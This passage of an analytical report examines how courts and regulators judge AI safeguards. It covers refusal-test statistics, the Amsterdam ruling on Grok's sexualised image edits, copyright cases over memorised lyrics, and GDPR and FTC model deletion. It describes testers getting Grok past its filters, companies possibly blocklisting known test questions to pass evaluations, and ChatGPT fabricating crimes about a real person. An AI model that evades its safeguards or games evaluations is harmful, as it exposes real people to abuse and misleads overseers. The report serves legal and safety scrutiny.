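| China's national standard | Checks on users' messages, suspensions | Further training when problems appear | 95% of forbidden questions refused, and at most 5% of legitimate ones |

### What a pass mark can show

A chatbot that refuses 285 of the 300 forbidden questions exactly meets the 95% threshold. If those questions are a random sample of the forbidden questions people might ask, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 3% to 8%. The test can therefore identify a very weak product but cannot reliably distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 6% one.

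Even a true failure rate of 5% is high for a dangerous request. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Chinese pass mark might be tolerable for mild insults but would be far too low for instructions on making a nerve agent.

A chatbot can also pass the overall test while failing completely on one kind of risk. The refusal bank covers 17 kinds of risk, with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose a chatbot answers all 20 questions about one risk in a bank of 500 and correctly refuses the other 480. A sample of 300 would include 12 of the 20 on average, and the chatbot may answer up to 15 and still pass, so it would pass about 95% of the time.

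A separate pass mark for each risk would expose this failure, but 20 questions are too few to establish a low failure rate. A chatbot that refuses all 20 could still fail about 14% of the time. Testers would need about 300 questions on that risk without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, or about 5,100 for all 17 risks. Testers can easily automate the asking, but someone still has to write the questions and check the answers.

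The result also depends on whether the company has seen the questions. A company that helps to compile the question bank could add every question to a list of blocked phrases and score 100%, even if its chatbot still answered the same questions when they were reworded. Regulators can reduce this problem by writing new questions for each test and keeping them secret. If a chatbot refuses 99% of the familiar questions but only 80% of the new ones, the company has probably prepared it for the known test questions rather than for the range of questions users ask.

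The subjects tested limit what a foreign court could infer from a pass. The 17 risks in the refusal bank concern discrimination and what China calls core socialist values. They include terrorism, pornography and content that undermines national unity. A high score may show that a chatbot avoids politics as Chinese law requires, but it is little evidence of how safe the chatbot's medical advice is. A wrong painkiller dose would come under the general test, which allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

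A company could also pass with filters alone, even though Article 14 mentions corrective training. A regulator would have to repeat the questions with the filters off to check whether training has corrected the model.

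## The Grok image-editing case: proving that a filter works

xAI's chatbot Grok had already malfunctioned several times in 2025 because of its system prompt. Around New Year 2026, it turned photographs of real people into sexualised images in enormous numbers. xAI added filters and told a Dutch court that Grok could no longer make such images, but Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had just got it to make one. The judge had to decide whether xAI's safeguards worked, with almost no test results and no set standard for how well they had to work. The EU had not yet banned sexual deepfakes.

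### Four fixes in sixteen days

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could have Grok edit pictures posted there. They could ask the @grok account on X, or press a button beside any picture to open the Grok app or website. Another button posted the result back to X. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini.

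The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that 23,338 of them appeared to show children. The group scaled up these figures from a sample, which was random according to a legal complaint quoted by Top Class Actions (2026), so the rough total is credible. But the figure for children looks more precise than a sample allows. The total also depends on where the group drew the line between a revealing picture and a sexualised one, and it leaves out images that users made in the app and never posted to X.

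A separate study by AI Forensics is consistent with this. It drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reports.

xAI and X responded with four changes. The table sets each one beside later evidence of a gap.

| Date in January | Reported change | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | Stronger safeguards against sexualised images of children, including input filters | On 9 March Offlimits obtained a sexualised picture of an invented girl who, it said, was about 14 |
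| 9th | Image generation for paying users only | In March Offlimits reported that free Grok accounts could still produce illegal images |
| 14th | Limits on using the @grok account to put real people in revealing clothes | Two days later The Guardian made videos of real women stripping to bikinis and posted one on X |
| 20th | Broader limits on images of real people in revealing clothes | On 9 March Offlimits obtained a sexualised video of a real person |

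xAI's lawyers later described the payment rule as applying to the @grok account, which may explain why free accounts still worked elsewhere.

### The denial and the test

On 4 February the foundation Offlimits demanded that xAI and X stop the images. It received no reply for a month. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

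The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, after Offlimits served its claim. They wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The two sides met on 9 March. When Offlimits said its tests still produced such images, the lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, so that the companies could investigate.

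Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again. Grok turned a photograph of a real person into a video that put the person in a sexualised context, without checking for consent. Offlimits sent its examples to the lawyers on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

The judgment is inconsistent about the date of the letter containing the denial. The chronology dates it to 6 March, but the reasoning dates it to the same day as the video. This hardly affects the result, because the companies repeated the denial at the hearing, three days after Offlimits made the video.

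### Why the judge doubted the safeguards

The ruling is the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026, ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2026:3106). Jahangir calls it the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent. xAI and X agreed that they should prevent both kinds of image, so Judge E.A. Messer had to decide only whether they were doing enough and whether an order with penalties was needed to make sure they did.

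Messer found problems in the companies' account before turning to the video. They said their safeguards made it impossible to generate child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. Their list of protected products covered Grok inside X and the chatbot at grok.com but apparently not the standalone phone app, and the judge could see no reason for the omission. This mattered because the editing button on X could send a user to that app.

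The judge found that the companies had given too little concrete proof that their measures worked, while Offlimits had shown at least justified doubt. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also emphasises this lack of proof. In practice, once Offlimits had produced the video, xAI had to prove that its filter worked. This seems fair, since xAI could run thousands of tests and examine its own records, while Offlimits could only use the product.

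The companies answered that they had rerun Offlimits's prompts and that Grok inside X had refused them. Messer held, without explaining the point in detail, that this did not remove the doubt. There are good technical reasons for that conclusion. The same request can produce different results on different attempts, so a system that let a request through 10% of the time would still refuse it ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The companies also reported refusals from only one of the routes to Grok. And they had the exact wording before the test, so they could have blocked that wording and little else. There is no evidence that they did, but the refusals don't rule it out.

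The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because doing so is illegal. Any maker faces this difficulty, since generating such an image to test a filter may be a crime. But a company that hasn't run the test cannot know that the result is impossible. xAI could probably have tested part of the system lawfully, for example by sending written requests through the input filter with the image generator disconnected.

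Messer was more cautious about the pictures of the invented girl. One was clearly sexualised but contained no explicit nudity, and the girl's age could not be established because she does not exist. The judge did not decide whether that picture was illegal and found only that users could push the limits, which was enough to leave some doubt about these safeguards too.

### Responsibility for what users request

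xAI argued that users generate the images and merely use Grok as a tool. Messer replied that this might matter to liability but did not prevent an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them alongside its users. European courts have long been able to order internet intermediaries to stop their users' infringements without holding the intermediaries liable. The judge called xAI an intermediary too, though it is an unusual one, because its own software makes the pictures.

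Someone suing xAI for damages could not simply rely on this ruling. Messer did find it sufficiently plausible that the companies were contributing "unlawfully and culpably" to a climate of online abuse, which helps such a claimant, but all these findings are provisional. The Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), treats the video's breach of privacy as established only *voorshands* (for the time being). Offlimits had not asked for damages, which helped it qualify for the lighter rules on who may sue in the public interest.

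xAI has continued to hold users responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Suing users may deter some of them, but a successful suit would not show that xAI had done enough to block the request.

### What the order demands

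The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also prohibited xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The Irish company that runs X in Europe may not offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaks either prohibition. X's American company may not offer it while Grok breaks the first prohibition, but the second doesn't count for that company because the court had no jurisdiction over images of invented people distributed outside the Netherlands.

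Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. Each must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not suspend it automatically.

The judge let xAI choose how to comply, whether by a filter, retraining or another method, but the order's limits are hard to build into software. A classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person lives in the Netherlands or whether they consented. The simplest way to comply is therefore to block the undressing of any real person, everywhere. Offlimits's lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir that the order requires the companies to stop offering the function worldwide, at least for pictures of Dutch people.

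The order doesn't allow for any errors either. If users made 1,000 independent attempts a day to undress Dutch residents, a filter that missed 0.1% of them would fail at least once on about 63% of days. If Offlimits could prove every breach, xAI would reach the €10 million limit in a little over five months. To reduce the daily risk of a failure to 5%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one in 20,000 attempts.

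Dutch judges can cancel or reduce such a penalty when obeying the order is impossible. xAI would struggle to use that rule, because it can always obey by switching off the editing of people's photographs.

### How much one video proves

A single successful bypass shows that a filter is imperfect, but not that it is unreasonable. The judgment does not record how many attempts Offlimits needed. If Offlimits succeeded once in ten tries, the 95% interval for the bypass rate on such requests would be about 0.3% to 45%. If it succeeded once in 1,000 tries, the interval would be about 0.003% to 0.6%. The video would look the same in both cases, although the filter is probably much better in the second.

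The number of attempts mattered less in this case because the companies had said that Grok did not permit such images, and one counterexample refutes that. If their lawyers had said instead that the filter stopped 99.9% of attempts, the video would not have contradicted them. Messer would have had to decide whether 99.9% was enough, which is a much harder question.

The type of proceeding also gave one video more weight as evidence. In a *kort geding*, the Dutch summary procedure for urgent cases, the judge decides what is plausible, usually without expert witnesses, and a court that later holds a full trial may disagree. Wrongly granting or wrongly refusing an order can do harm, but the companies had made an unnecessary order seem to do little. Messer pointed out that if the images really were impossible to make, as the companies said, they would never pay a penalty. That reasoning works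 well against a categorical denial, but it would be harsh on a company that honestly disclosed a small failure rate, because that company would expect to pay.

xAI had a reasonable case that it did not present consistently. According to the Cyprus Mail, it argued at the hearing that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users do. The first part is almost certainly true, since determined testers have beaten most published safeguards. The company had also changed the product four times in January, and it had only a day to study Offlimits's examples before the hearing.

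But xAI could have used a much stricter filter. Few people have a legitimate need to undress someone in a photograph, and those who do could prove consent in some other way. xAI could therefore have set a very low threshold for blocking without false refusals doing much harm.

In a damages trial, much would depend on when Grok made the image. Someone whose picture it altered on 3 January would be suing over the product as it was before most of the fixes, so the quality of the March filter would be irrelevant. She could argue that the limits xAI added on 14 January were probably feasible at launch, 16 days earlier. In an American federal court, Rule 407 would normally let her use those limits as evidence only if xAI disputed that they had been feasible.

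Someone whose picture Grok altered in March would have a harder case. xAI could bring experts, present the filter's failure rate and argue that it had taken reasonable care. She would have to prove more than a gap in the filter, perhaps by showing that competitors' filters blocked the same request or that xAI had left the phone app unprotected.

To prove that its filter worked, xAI would have needed test results from before the dispute. If it had tried 3,000 varied requests on each route to Grok and seen no failures, it could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of similar requests got through. Outside testers who kept their prompts secret could have checked this and looked for new ways around the filter. A record of how quickly xAI closed each reported gap would also have helped, since some users will get past any filter.

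### Regulators look at the launch as well as the fix

The British regulator's case shows that a prompt fix can end one part of an investigation and leave another open. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Three days later, when X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images, Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept investigating what had gone wrong.

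In October, Ofcom reported that users who had not proved they were adults had been able to view some pornography on X under specific conditions. This was not directly related to the Grok reports. X changed its age controls immediately, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding, though it may return to it. Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. By 14 October, the date of the update, it had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, and it planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

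One remaining duty is to assess the risk of illegal content properly. A filter added in January can reduce later danger, but it does not replace an assessment that X should have made in December. The same problem arises in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 26 January that the Commission would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including whether X sent it a risk report before launching functions that critically changed the platform's risks.

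That case was still pending in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X could have broken its duty to assess risks even if its January filters had worked perfectly. The Commission would still need to know how well the filters worked to decide whether X must do more now.

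Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a third investigation in February, under EU data protection law. The investigation concerns the use of personal data, so the commission could find that xAI broke the law in how it handled a photograph even if nobody had shared the edited image.

### The lawsuits over missing guardrails

American claimants are seeking compensation, and their complaints focus on safeguards that xAI allegedly omitted. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes the proposed class action that the South Carolina woman filed on 23 January. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September a federal judge in California refused to pause a suit by women depicted in such images or move it to Texas. The city of Baltimore also sued in March.

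The most detailed account of the alleged omissions is the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed on 16 March for three young women and girls from Tennessee. It lists measures that it calls industry standard, such as removing sexual content from training data, hiring outsiders to attack a model before release, filtering requests, checking finished images with a classifier and matching them against known abuse images. It alleges that nearly all other AI companies adopted such guardrails and that xAI did not. The plaintiffs claim a design defect under both strict liability and negligence. Most of the measures are wrapper-level fixes, so an expert could test an existing filter on the plaintiffs' images without training another model.

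Some of the complaint's technical claims are too strong. It states that system prompts override anything a user types, which tests on chatbots have repeatedly disproved. It also alleges that nobody can prevent a model that can make sexualised images of adults from making them of children. If so, no filter aimed only at images of children would be adequate, and xAI's decision to offer "spicy" adult content would be the defect. This claim is as absolute as xAI's denial in Amsterdam, and xAI's experts could attack it the same way, by showing that a classifier can usually distinguish images of adults from images of children. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that a classifier that is usually right is still inadequate for this kind of image.

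The complaint also alleges that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, and that customers used those companies' apps to make abuse images. A filter that xAI installed only in Grok would not protect anyone from images made with those apps. Lieff Cabraser says an amended complaint adds two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which allegedly released downloadable model weights without adequate safeguards.

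Since 1 August, Minnesota has gone beyond asking for reasonable guardrails and banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without consent, with fines of $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI sued to block the law with support from the US Justice Department. Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction in early September, noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). Techdirt, a critic of xAI, still objects in *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law is not narrowly tailored.

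Users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of the Labour MP Jess Asato after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. In June, she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She wants damages, and in July she asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible.

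A filter could satisfy that request only if the order also barred xAI from removing or weakening it. The order would also need to define "effective", or the parties could end up arguing over a single image, as they did in Amsterdam. If the order protected only Asato, xAI would probably have to store a template of her face and compare it with the people in other users' photographs, which would mean processing more personal data. Blocking such edits of anyone's photograph would avoid that, and would also protect people who cannot afford to go to the High Court.

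## Copyright and personal data: when the model itself is the breach

Jess Asato's lawyers object both to the pictures Grok made of her and to the way xAI trained Grok, and a filter can stop only the pictures. Whether that is enough depends on what the law forbids. If it forbids an output, such as publishing someone's song lyrics, a filter that reliably blocks the lyrics ends the breach. But the law may also forbid a company from keeping certain material in a model's weights, or from training on material it had no right to use. An output filter ends neither breach, and it makes forbidden material in the weights harder to detect.

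In copyright, two courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025 and appeared to disagree.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. With web search switched off, its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it answered with slightly altered versions. Some tests used custom chatbots whose instructions described them as experts who knew every song, but the court still considered the questions simple.

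The regional court's judgment of 11 November 2025, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), bans OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its language models and separately bans it from reproducing them in ChatGPT's replies. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. The court also held OpenAI liable for damages.

The first ban depends on the court's finding that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The models reproduced them so closely in answer to simple questions that the judges concluded they had been memorised. Under German law, a work counts as copied if it exists in a fixed form that someone can make perceptible, even indirectly. It did not matter that nobody could identify which weights held a verse. OpenAI relied on an exception for text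 and data mining, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied it only to copies made while preparing the training data, not to the training itself.

A perfect output filter would satisfy the second ban but leave OpenAI in breach of the first. OpenAI told the court that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany, and it asked for at least six months to comply with any order. The order gives no such period. It lets GEMA enforce each ban during an appeal if GEMA puts up €200,000 as security. That is very low if the judges expected OpenAI to close its German business.

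OpenAI could also comply without retraining. The ban covers only copying without GEMA's consent, so a licence would make the same weights lawful. OpenAI complained that GEMA was suing to make it buy one. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* describes the first ban as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. If that is right, OpenAI could instead run the models on servers in another country, though it might face a similar claim there. The same summary lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

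The regional court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American company whose software turns short descriptions into songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four infringements: copying songs in the United States for training, memorising them in the model, offering that model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its output. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but is still a copy. The judges applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. They found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs.

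The order in Munich Regional Court I (2026) therefore forbids Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno also has to pay damages. Neither a filter nor unlearning can help Suno comply with the training ban, because both come after the copying.

### A picture library in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. By then Getty had dropped its two most obvious copyright claims. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain. It also gave up its claim about infringing pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them and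 Getty accepted that this had "substantially achieved" what it wanted from the court.

A filter therefore disposed of one claim before judgment, although it may have blocked little more than the prompts in the evidence.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the weights. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and Getty agreed that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs.

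The file sizes show why Getty conceded this. One training dataset, LAION-5B, takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, around 64,000 times less. If the dataset holds about five billion images, as its name suggests, the weights have room for less than one byte per image, which is too little to store them all.

A model too small to store all its training data can still have stored a few items. The experts in Getty's case against Stability AI agreed that Stable Diffusion sometimes produces near-identical copies of training images, mainly images that appeared many times in the data. Getty had no evidence that this had happened to any of its own photographs. In the Munich case against OpenAI, the lyrics of the nine songs would take up only a few thousand bytes each, so arguing that the model was too small to store its training data would not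 have helped OpenAI.

The Munich court in the Suno case and the English court probably disagree less than The Freelance suggests when it writes that one directly contradicted the other. The Munich judges found memorised copies and held that they infringed, whereas nobody alleged any in the case before Smith. A photographer who could show that a model had memorised a particular picture might win under her reasoning, but only if the model had been downloaded, because Smith found that people who use Stable Diffusion through a service hosted abroad do not import anything.

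Smith's ruling may not last. She gave Getty permission to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) quotes her view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. The hearing is scheduled for November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy of the work. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a company could be liable for distributing a model in Britain because of how it trained the model abroad, and neither a filter nor unlearning would change how the model was trained.

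### The filter that music publishers accepted

American music publishers, led by Concord, sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. They asked the court to order Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against infringing output and to stop using their lyrics to train future models. The two sides settled the request about guardrails, and the judge signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

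The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails on its current products and apply consistent ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as it does not "materially diminish" how well they work. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and say in writing either how and when it will fix the problem or that it will not. The publishers can also go straight to the judge, who can enforce the agreement.

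These terms suit a wrapper-level fix because they let Anthropic improve the filter but not quietly weaken it. However, the agreement doesn't specify a bypass rate, so if the publishers alleged in 2027 that the guardrails had become weaker, the parties would first have to argue about how well the guardrails worked in January 2025.

The agreement leaves open whether Anthropic could lawfully train on the lyrics, and it does not admit liability. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban the training while the case continued. She also dismissed several other claims but allowed the publishers to amend them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), one reason was that the publishers had not shown that any users had generated copies of the lyrics. An effective filter would make that harder to show, so it helps a maker defend against claims about output even if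 it doesn't help against claims about training.

In another American case, a federal appeals court in September 2026 upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). Ross's service answered questions by finding existing court opinions, so it did not need to show customers Westlaw's text. Filtering its answers would not have cured the infringement, which lay in the copying for training.

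Makers still need filters for claims about a model's output. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's replies infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow the opinion.

### Correcting a fact about a person

European data protection law covers output too, and the Amsterdam judge relied on it in the Grok case. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people rights over the information a company holds about them. Its accuracy rule requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. A person can demand correction, and in some circumstances erasure, such as when the company processed the data unlawfully.

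These rights are easy to apply to a customer database, where an employee can find a wrong birthday and replace it, but a language model has no entry for the birthday that someone could edit. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, but that it could block replies to prompts containing his name, which would also block all other information about him.

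A second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children. By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story. But noyb objected that the model might still contain the false information, and that a company cannot comply by hiding false information from users while continuing to process it.

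This argument is stronger for the birthday than for the murders. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong date, its weights probably favour that date, and a filter would not change that. The murder story may never have existed before ChatGPT wrote it. The model could have put it together from a name, a town and a common kind of news story. In that case there is no stored false record to correct, only a tendency to invent, which retraining might reduce but not eliminate.

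Blocking a name is also a crude fix. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating that claim, but it also kept it from saying that Hood had helped to expose the bribery, and from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

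### What European regulators accept

European regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. If that is right, a good output filter could satisfy a request for erasure.

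The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract those data from it or obtain them through questions, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the maker or someone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The maker can switch off its own filter, so a filter alone is unlikely to make a model anonymous.

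The Board does give filters a smaller role. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using personal data must show that those interests outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The opinion lists output filters, and techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training, as measures that can reduce this effect. A filter may therefore help make the use of a model lawful even though the personal data remain inside it.

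The European Data Protection Board distinguishes several situations in which a company has trained a model unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and the same company uses it, the regulator has to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If a different company deploys the model, it should first make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect its later use. The FTC's deletion orders in the United States are stricter.

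Regulators can impose fines, restrict the use of a model or order the company to erase the unlawfully used data. If nothing milder is adequate, they can order the company to erase the model itself. The measure has to be proportionate, and a regulator may consider whether the company could correct the problem by retraining.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already accepted much less. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing inaccurate answers, the lack of an age check, poor information for the public and no apparent legal basis for the training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing a fuller privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users to confirm their age. People could also ask OpenAI to erase inaccurate information, although the company said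 correcting it was technically impossible for the time being.

None of the changes that brought ChatGPT back required OpenAI to retrain the model. The Garante restored access but kept pursuing its case over OpenAI's earlier conduct, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

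### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly required companies to delete models as well as data, going further than any European data protection authority did in the ChatGPT case.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and face recognition models built with users' photos |
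| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Its diet app collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission | The data, and any algorithms built from them |
| Ring | 2023 | Staff could watch customers' private videos, and the company trained algorithms on videos without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves | Shoppers' images, and models or algorithms derived from them |
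| Avast | 2024 | It sold browsing data collected by software that promised privacy | The data passed to its subsidiary, and products or algorithms derived from them |

Everalbum is the clearest example of a breach that no filter could cure. A face recognition model never needs to show anyone the photographs it learned from, so it has no forbidden output to block. But its accuracy comes partly from those photographs. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to give up "the fruits of its deception". Deleting only the photographs would have let Everalbum keep most of what it gained.

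Rite Aid is a weaker example. The FTC complained mainly that the pharmacy chain had used poor images, had not tested the system's accuracy and had not trained its staff properly. Better images, a stricter match threshold and a human check might have prevented many of the false accusations without any change to the model. The order reflects this. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and requires testing and monitoring if the company starts again after that.

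All five companies agreed to their orders, so the cases do not show that a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it. The cases also involved specialised systems, which are much cheaper to replace than a large chatbot. The Everalbum order covers any model built even partly with the users' photos. Applied to a general-purpose model, the same wording could require destroying years of work because of a tiny share of the training data. A judge might well prefer a licence, a payment or a retrained model.

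### Telling a hidden copy from a missing one

When a filter blocks a reply, an outside tester cannot easily tell whether the model learned the lyrics. The Munich court inferred from the model's output that its weights contained them. If OpenAI had effectively blocked the nine songs before GEMA prompted the model for them, GEMA would have had much less evidence for a ban that a filter does not satisfy.

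An expert with access to the bare model can also look for memorised text by checking the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next word. Suppose it gives each correct word of a 50-word verse a probability of 98%, given the words before it. The probability of the whole verse is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a verse it has never seen, the correct words might average 20%, and 0.2⁵⁰ is effectively zero. An output filter does not change these probabilities. According to the Munich judgment, researchers can combine such measures to detect memorised text even without seeing the training data, and OpenAI has offered some of the probabilities through its API.

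A high probability is good evidence that the model has memorised a distinctive verse, but a repetitive refrain may be easy to guess. A low probability is much weaker evidence that the text is absent, because rewording a question can still recover material after unlearning, as Gupta and colleagues found.

The law does not strictly require proof that a work or personal data is absent from the model, however. The Munich court asked whether simple questions could reproduce the lyrics, and the European regulators ask what someone could extract by reasonably likely means. Both tests define what a model contains partly by what people can get out of it. A model might therefore pass if experts could extract a song only after weeks of attacks, even though some trace of the song remains in its weights.

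This makes the line between a model's output and its contents less sharp than it first appears, but a filter still stops only customers from recovering the material, not the maker, an employee or anyone else with a copy of the weights. Successful unlearning, which changes the weights themselves, would make the material harder to recover for all of them.

These tests matter much less when the breach is in how the company made the model. An expert may be able to show that a model memorised a photograph, but cannot prove from the model's weights alone that the photograph was never in the training data. To prove that, the company needs records of what data it collected, where it got the data and which models it trained on it.

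## Recalls, court orders and settlements: who decides that a repair is enough

Deleting a model is the harshest remedy that American regulators have imposed on AI companies. Product safety law usually starts with milder remedies, requiring the maker of a dangerous car or toy to repair it, replace it or refund the price. The rules differ on who chooses among these remedies and what happens when a repair fails.

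| Products | Who chooses the remedy | If the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | The maker | The maker must replace the car or refund its price, minus depreciation |
| Toys and most other household goods in the United States | Usually the maker, in a plan agreed with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), though the CPSC can choose after a hearing | The CPSC can order changes to the plan |
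| Consumer goods in the European Union | The customer, normally from at least two of the three | The customer can demand a refund |

A refund is often the only sensible choice for a cheap toy with a dangerous shape. CPSC's *Zippee Silicone Activity Toys Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2025) announced refunds for about 117,500 toys whose round ends could choke a child. A software maker can repair every connected copy remotely for very little money, so it will nearly always choose repair, and the argument will then be about whether the repair worked.

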